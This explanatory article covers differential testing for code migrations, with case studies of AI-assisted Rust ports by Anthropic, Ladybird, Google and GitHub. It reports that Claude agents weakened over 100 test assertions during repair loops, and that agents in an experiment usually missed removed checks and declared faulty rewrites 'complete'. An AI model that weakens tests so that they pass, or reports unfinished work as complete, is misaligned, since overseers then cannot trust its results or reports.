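If a candidate should return ann before bob but takes the order from a set, it will be right on about half of runs. Ten runs with different hash seeds would all miss the fault about one time in a thousand. Setting `PYTHONHASHSEED=0` gives the same order every time for a given version of Python, which helps a developer reproduce a failure. But a tester who always used that setting could pass the faulty candidate every time.

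Sorting both results before comparing them would remove the variation, and is reasonable when order doesn't matter. But in the HumanEval task that asked for shared elements in sorted order, ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then lost the order by converting the list to a set. Sorting the output before the comparison would have hidden this bug.

Programs that use random numbers are harder to compare across languages or libraries, because the same seed can produce different numbers. With a seed of 42, Python's `random.random()` first returns 0.6394, while NumPy's `numpy.random.rand()` returns 0.3745. A tester can generate a list of numbers once and have both programs read from it. But if the candidate uses one extra number early on, all its later results may differ from the reference's and still be correct. The tester can then run each program many times and compare the spread of results.

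Fixing the random seed in a test can hide a serious fault. Suppose a website generates random password-reset codes. The reference seeds its random number generator with an unpredictable value, while the candidate always uses 42. If the harness also sets the reference's seed to 42, the two versions produce matching codes, although an attacker could predict all of the candidate's codes. The tester should also start the candidate several times without setting a seed and check that the codes differ between runs.

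### Database engines

Besides integer division and the `||` operator, database systems differ in how they handle missing values, capital letters and rounding. The following results are for default settings.

| Test | SQLite | PostgreSQL | MySQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest of the ages 30 and NULL, using `ORDER BY age LIMIT 1` | NULL | 30 | NULL |
| Whether `'a' = 'A'` | False | False | True |
| 2.5 converted to a whole number with `CAST` | 2 | 3 | 3 |

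`ORDER BY age` puts missing ages first in SQLite and MySQL but last in PostgreSQL. `ORDER BY age IS NULL, age` puts them last in all three. A test table with no missing ages would not reveal the difference.

The second depends on *collation*, the rules a database uses to compare and sort text. A search for the username "ann" also finds "Ann" in MySQL but not in the other two. A tester can include names that differ only in capital letters or accents, and set the collation explicitly. Converting all results to lower case before comparing them is risky, because "Ann" and "ann" may belong to different people.

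The third is a difference in rounding. SQLite's `CAST` discards the fraction, while the others round 2.5 up. A translated query should specify the rounding it needs, for example by calling a function that rounds down. The test data should include halves and negative numbers. Rows that expose this fault can be as rare as those that expose the integer division fault, because whole numbers and values such as 2.3 give the same result in all of them.

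`LIMIT` without `ORDER BY` is unpredictable even within one system, because SQL doesn't define which rows the query should return. Suppose a table contains Ann and then Bob, and a program updates Ann's age. In PostgreSQL, `SELECT name FROM people LIMIT 1` usually returns Ann before the update and Bob after it, because PostgreSQL stores the updated row as a new copy behind Bob's. SQLite normally still returns Ann. Adding `ORDER BY id` makes the result predictable if each person has a different id. If any person will do, the comparator should check that the returned name is in the table.

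Sorting the returned rows can't fix this, because one query returned only Ann and the other only Bob. Comparing only row counts would remove the mismatch, but it would also accept a query that always returned the wrong person.

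## Migrations checked against the running system

A service in daily use provides a constant supply of real inputs and a reference output for each. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes how the company used both to check a replacement that Claude had largely written. Customers' programs and Anthropic's own apps, such as Claude Code, use the Messages API to send prompts to Claude and receive its replies. Traffic grew about 1,800-fold between early 2024 and autumn 2026, and Rust needs far less processor time per request than Python.

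Claude wrote a first version of the core request path for Anthropic's API in about a week, but making it ready for customers took months, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Used Claude to Rebuild Its API in Rust* (2026). Anthropic announced on 25 November that the move to Rust was complete and had cut processor use per request by about 70%.

The checking took so much longer because customers of a live service come to depend on quirks that no test covers. Suppose a customer's program mistakenly sends the same setting twice in one message. Python's standard reader for JSON, the text format that most web services use, keeps the second value. Rust's most widely used JSON library normally reports an error when it reads such a message into a fixed structure, so the customer's program would stop working when the service switched to Rust.

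### Two match rates from the same month

In April 2026 the Rust version passed about 98% of its tests, but it matched the Python version on only about a quarter of the production inputs that Anthropic compared. Both figures can be right because the first is a share of the tests somebody wrote and the second is a share of production inputs.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 tests fail, for a pass rate of 98%. One of the failing tests checks a field that appears in 70% of real replies. That fault lowers the test pass rate by 0.1 percentage points and the match rate in the production comparison by 70 points.

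A whole reply is also harder to match than a single assertion. If a reply has 30 fields, and each field matches 95.5% of the time independently of the others, the chance that all 30 match is

0.955³⁰ ≈ 0.25

So a program can be nearly right everywhere and still match on only a quarter of its replies.

Neither figure is a failure rate for customers, who were still getting the Python version's replies during the comparison. Many of the mismatches would also have been harmless after the switch. By default, Python's JSON writer puts a space after each comma and writes é as the code \u00e9, while the usual Rust library leaves out the space and writes é itself. A byte-by-byte comparator would reject nearly every reply, although any program that reads JSON would get the same data from both versions.

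To estimate the failure rate for customers, a tester would have to weight each difference by how often it occurs in real traffic and decide which differences matter.

### Shadow traffic and replay

*Shadow traffic* consists of live requests that a harness copies to a new system. The old system still answers the customer, while the harness compares the two systems' results and discards the new one's. The idea is older than language models. In 2016 GitHub released Scientist, a library that runs both old and new code in a live program, records any difference and always returns the old code's result.

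A language model API is harder to compare because the model chooses its words partly at random. If both versions asked Claude to suggest a name for a cat, one might get Luna and the other Felix, and the comparison would report a mismatch even though both programs were correct. Anthropic obtained one model reply per request and replayed it to both versions, so any remaining difference had to come from the API code. This also avoided the cost of running the model twice.

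Replaying stored replies can miss errors in the requests sent to the model. Suppose a customer limits the reply to 100 tokens (pieces of words) and the new version mistakenly passes on a limit of 1,000. The harness replays the same stored reply either way, so the outputs match. To catch this error, the harness must also compare the requests that the two versions would send to the model. Timing faults are harder to catch. If the harness delivers a stored reply all at once, the test doesn't cover a customer disconnecting halfway through a slow reply.

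Copied requests can also repeat side effects. Anthropic billed each request once, so customers didn't pay for the test. The simplest way to do this is to switch off billing in the new version, but then the comparison doesn't cover the billing code. A harness can instead have the new version calculate the charge without collecting it, and compare the result with the old version's charge. The same problem and solution apply to any service that sends email, deletes files or writes to a shared database.

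Customers' prompts are private, and there were too many mismatches to read one by one, so Anthropic grouped the differences without reading customer content. One way to do this is to record the name of the differing field, the two data types and the settings in use, but not the text. Forty thousand mismatches might then reduce to a single entry, such as a field that the new version leaves out whenever the customer asks for a streamed reply. Faults that depend on the text are harder to diagnose this way. If the new version corrupts a reply only when it splits an emoji between two chunks, engineers would see that the text differs but not why.

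### Repairs by agents

Anthropic ran three verification loops in which teams of Claude agents found and fixed differences between the versions. Repair loops weaken the evidence from a check. With live traffic, a tester can easily correct for this by freezing the program and running it on the next day's requests, which are new to both the agents and the harness.

If a frozen version matched on ten million fresh requests, the 3/n rule would put its mismatch rate below about 3 in 10 million, provided the requests were independent and their mix stayed the same. The mix will probably change soon, though. Traffic grew 1,800-fold in a little over two and a half years, so it doubled about every three months if the growth was steady. A version that matched everything in April would handle four times as much traffic in October, some of it from new customers who use the API in new ways.

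An audit found that the agents had weakened more than 100 assertions, the lines of a test that specify what must be true. It is easy to weaken an assertion without making the test look broken. For example, a test might require the error code 400, which means that the customer's request was malformed. If an agent changes this to accept any code of 400 or above, the test also passes on code 500, which means that the server failed. Weakened tests still count towards the pass rate, so if any of these changes came before April, the Rust version's 98% was too high.

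Comparison with the Python version is less exposed to this problem, provided the agents can't edit the comparator. But matching outputs alone don't justify a repair, and in one case an engineer rejected a fix that had made the outputs match. A fix can special-case the one kind of request that exposed the fault, which removes the mismatch but leaves the cause in place. It can also copy a bug that the owner would rather remove.

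assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting* gives a further reason not to rely on an agent's statement that a rewrite is complete. The experimenters took finished rewrites of real TypeScript code and removed one check from each, such that the program's behaviour changed. They gave an agent the result, along with the log of the session that had supposedly written and approved it. A hidden test failed until the agent restored the missing check.

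| What the agent had to verify | Sessions in which it restored the check |
|---|---|
| Code moved to new files, with old and new side by side in the log | 36 of 36 |
| A rewrite that kept each old check as one matching rule | 11 of 11 |
| A 693-line rewrite | 2 of 17 |
| A 2,782-line rewrite | 8 of 74 |

The last row covers 12 models. In another test, based on a fault the company had shipped, 10 of 11 sessions ended with the verdict "complete". The limits on which files the agents could edit prevented a correct fix, but the agents could have reported the fault.

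The most likely explanation is that agents notice an omission when each old check has a visible counterpart in the new code. The experiment doesn't isolate that cause, and all the code came from one company. If the explanation is right, a port that closely follows the original is easier to review than one that restructures it.

### Ladybird's two front ends in lockstep

The developers of Ladybird, an open-source web browser written in C++, deliberately kept old and new code aligned. In February 2026 the project's founder, Kling, used two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to port the front end of the browser's JavaScript engine to Rust. *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI* (Kling, 2026) reports that the port has about 25,000 lines and took about two weeks. Kling chose what to translate and in what order, gave the agents hundreds of small prompts, and then had different models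 check the result for mistakes.

The front end turns the text of a script into instructions that the engine can run. A *lexer* splits the text into words and symbols, a *parser* arranges them into a *syntax tree* that shows which operation applies to what, and a generator converts the tree into *bytecode*, the engine's own instruction set. Kling required the two versions to produce byte-for-byte identical output, and every syntax tree and all the bytecode that he compared matched. He also found that the move to Rust broke no previously passing test among the 52,898 in test262, the standard conformance suite for JavaScript, or 12,461 of Ladybird's own, though the engine does not necessarily pass them all.

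Kling also built a *lockstep* mode, in which the browser runs both front ends on every script it loads and compares the results, and then browsed the web with it. Like shadow traffic, this takes inputs from real use, but the comparison happens inside the program, where the harness can inspect each stage.

Comparing the stages reveals faults that don't show in the final output. For example, a faulty parser might read a − b − c as a − (b − c), when JavaScript's rules require (a − b) − c.

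| a | b | c | Correct result | Faulty result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

The results differ only when c isn't zero, so a page where c is zero would look normal. The syntax trees differ whatever the values are, even if the page never runs that line, because the parser has to read the whole script. Comparing the stages also helps locate the fault. If the trees match but the bytecode doesn't, the fault is in the bytecode generator.

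Comparing bytecode works particularly well here because Kling ported only the front end, and the same C++ code runs the bytecode from either version. If both versions produce identical bytecode for a script, the script will behave the same way on any data, apart from any difference in front-end speed. One match therefore covers every value the script's variables could take, which no number of tests of the final output could do. But it covers only that script, and a malicious page written to confuse the parser might be unlike anything in test262 or on the sites Kling visited.

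Such a strict comparator would reject many correct programs. If the C++ version kept a in register 1 and b in register 2, and the Rust version swapped them, both would calculate the right sum but their bytecode would differ. Kling avoided this by making the Rust code copy details of the C++ version, including how it assigns registers. He acknowledges that the result doesn't look like normal Rust, and plans to simplify it once the project is ready to retire the C++ version. The current Rust version could be the reference for checking the simplified code, though any change to how registers are assigned would end the byte-for-byte match.

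### A decoder whose reference was wrong

Google used a comparably strict check when rewriting giflib, a widely used C library that reads GIF images, in Rust. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* presents the rewrite as a way to reduce memory errors. Two engineers, Bastian Kersting and Max Hils, had Google's Gemini model translate about 3,000 lines of C. They kept the original function names so that existing C programs could call the new version. People had to correct some of the model's pointer handling, especially where Rust and C code exchange data. The figures in this account come from 何 (2026), *谷歌Gemini AI助C程式碼移植Rust 意外揪出零日漏洞*.

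The engineers then ran both versions on more than 30 million real GIF files and required every decoded image to match bit for bit. Exact comparison suits this task because GIF decoding involves no rounding or random choices. The engineers also fuzzed both versions for six days, running 200 million iterations. Real files show whether ordinary images still work, but most of them are valid, so fuzzing helps test the damaged files an attacker would send.

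Fuzzing exposed two faults in the original C code. The code for LZW, the compression method GIF uses, mishandled an unusual case, and an earlier patch to the library had introduced a write outside the program's reserved memory. Because the C code was the trusted reference, a team that required the new code to match it on every input would have had to copy both faults.

Outside researchers later reported the memory fault, now listed as CVE-2026-26740. Google says its servers were already running the Rust version by then and weren't vulnerable. The outside report is good evidence that the rewrite removed at least one serious vulnerability, and it doesn't depend on Google's opinion of its own code.

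The Rust version ran about as fast as the C one. Google also removed the *sandbox* that had isolated image decoding from the rest of the system, which shortened the slowest responses. Removing it makes the check more important, because a sandbox limits the damage from faults that testing missed. Rust can't verify a raw pointer that arrives from a C program, so the safety of the code at that boundary still depends on the programmer, and Gemini's work needed the most correction there. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) likewise concludes that such translations need continuing human oversight.

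### The Copilot runtime, replaced piece by piece

GitHub's port of the Copilot runtime, the program that runs its coding agents, was far larger and relied more on tests. The new version, which replaced TypeScript code, has 800,000 lines of Rust in production, according to *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026). InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review, and that GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout.

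N-API, an interface through which a JavaScript program calls compiled code, made this possible. The developers could replace one part with Rust while the rest stayed in TypeScript, and both ran as one program. Each release tested the newest Rust parts in real use. If something broke, the developers could check the parts that had just changed first, whereas a team that switches everything at once has to search the whole program. The disadvantage is that data crosses between the languages at many temporary boundaries, and each crossing can introduce a fault.

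The pull requests were probably hard to review. If the 800,000 lines were split evenly among them, each contained about 6,250. That is more than twice the length of the longest rewrite in assay's experiment, where agents restored the missing check in only 8 of 74 sessions. Human reviewers may do better, but they would still have to compare thousands of lines with an original in another language.

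The reference also changed during the port. *Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub as saying that the rest of the team kept expanding the runtime. If a developer translates a function on Monday and a colleague fixes a bug in the TypeScript on Tuesday, Monday's comparison is out of date. Anthropic would have had the same problem if its engineers had changed the Python API during the months of checking. Shadow traffic would reveal a missing change as soon as a request depended on it, whereas a test suite would reveal it only if the colleague had also added a test.

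Downie recalls that an earlier migration, of a blogging program called DasBlog, also had to keep old web addresses working and let users log in with their existing passwords. If the new version stored passwords in a new format and couldn't read the old one, no existing user could log in. A harness that starts both versions with empty databases would miss this fault, because every newly created account would work in both.

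### Inputs, strictness and cost

| Migration | Inputs | What had to match | Reported time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Messages API | Tests and customers' live requests | The two versions' results, given the same model reply | A week to write, months to check |
| Ladybird's JavaScript front end | 65,359 tests and the pages Kling visited | Every byte of the syntax trees and bytecode | Two weeks |
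| Google's giflib | 30 million real files and 200 million fuzzing iterations | Every bit of the decoded image | Six days for the fuzzing |
| GitHub's Copilot runtime | Automated tests, with human review | Whatever each test asserted | 14.5 weeks |

The two strictest comparisons involved a decoder, which turns a file into an image, and a parser, which turns text into a tree. Both always give the same output for the same input and have few side effects. An API or an agent runtime interacts with networks, accounts, other programs and a model whose output varies randomly, so developers have to build something like replay before they can compare anything exactly.

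The amount of code was a poor predictor of checking time. Ladybird's 25,000 lines took two weeks in all because a large conformance suite already existed and the required output was exact. Anthropic's first version took half that time to write but then needed months of verification because nobody had fully defined what customers relied on.

The Copilot port is harder to judge than the other three because it relied on a test suite. The Bun port also relied on one, and Sumner counted 19 regressions in it after every test had passed.

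Published prices for migrations leave out most of the cost. Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited the port to one engineer and $120,000 in tokens. That figure, about 15 cents a line, excludes the engineer's pay, the reviewers' time and the work of writing the original tests, without which nobody could have trusted the result. Toub is more careful than the headlines and describes the port as "primarily" the work of one developer.

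### What the companies' accounts cannot show

*Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes another successful migration, in which Microsoft moved a runtime from Python to Rust while people were using it. Companies are much more likely to publicize successful migrations than failed ones, because they have little reason to publish the details of a project they abandoned. If 20 companies had tried and only the five that succeeded wrote about it, readers would see five successes out of five. These accounts show that a large migration of this kind can work, but not how often it does.

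Three of the four main cases come from companies that sell the model or the coding tool used. Ladybird sells neither and had one of the cleanest results, but it was also one of the easiest programs to compare. The claimed time savings are guesses, because no one ported the same code by hand. Kling estimates that the port would have taken him several months by hand, and Toub that a team would have needed a year or two. Both are experienced programmers and may well be right. Without a manual port, there is also no record of how many faults a human translation would have contained.

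When a team reports no regressions after a migration, it means that nobody found and reported one. Suppose a difference affects 50 customers, and each has a 1% chance of noticing it, connecting it with the migration and reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. Customers report crashes, but they often don't report a slightly wrong total in a monthly summary, and an attacker who finds a useful difference will keep quiet about it.

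Outsiders can check some of these claims. Google published its library as giflib-rs and Ladybird's code is public, so anyone can run the old and new versions on their own inputs, as Hassnain did with other C-to-Rust translations. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the comparison on its customers' requests, because those requests are private.

Even Anthropic can repeat the shadow comparison only until it switches off the Python version. The comparison covers only requests that arrive while both versions are running, so it can miss rare conditions. The next 29 February, for example, is in 2028. If the Python version is off by then and the Rust code mishandles that date, there will be no reference output to reveal the error.
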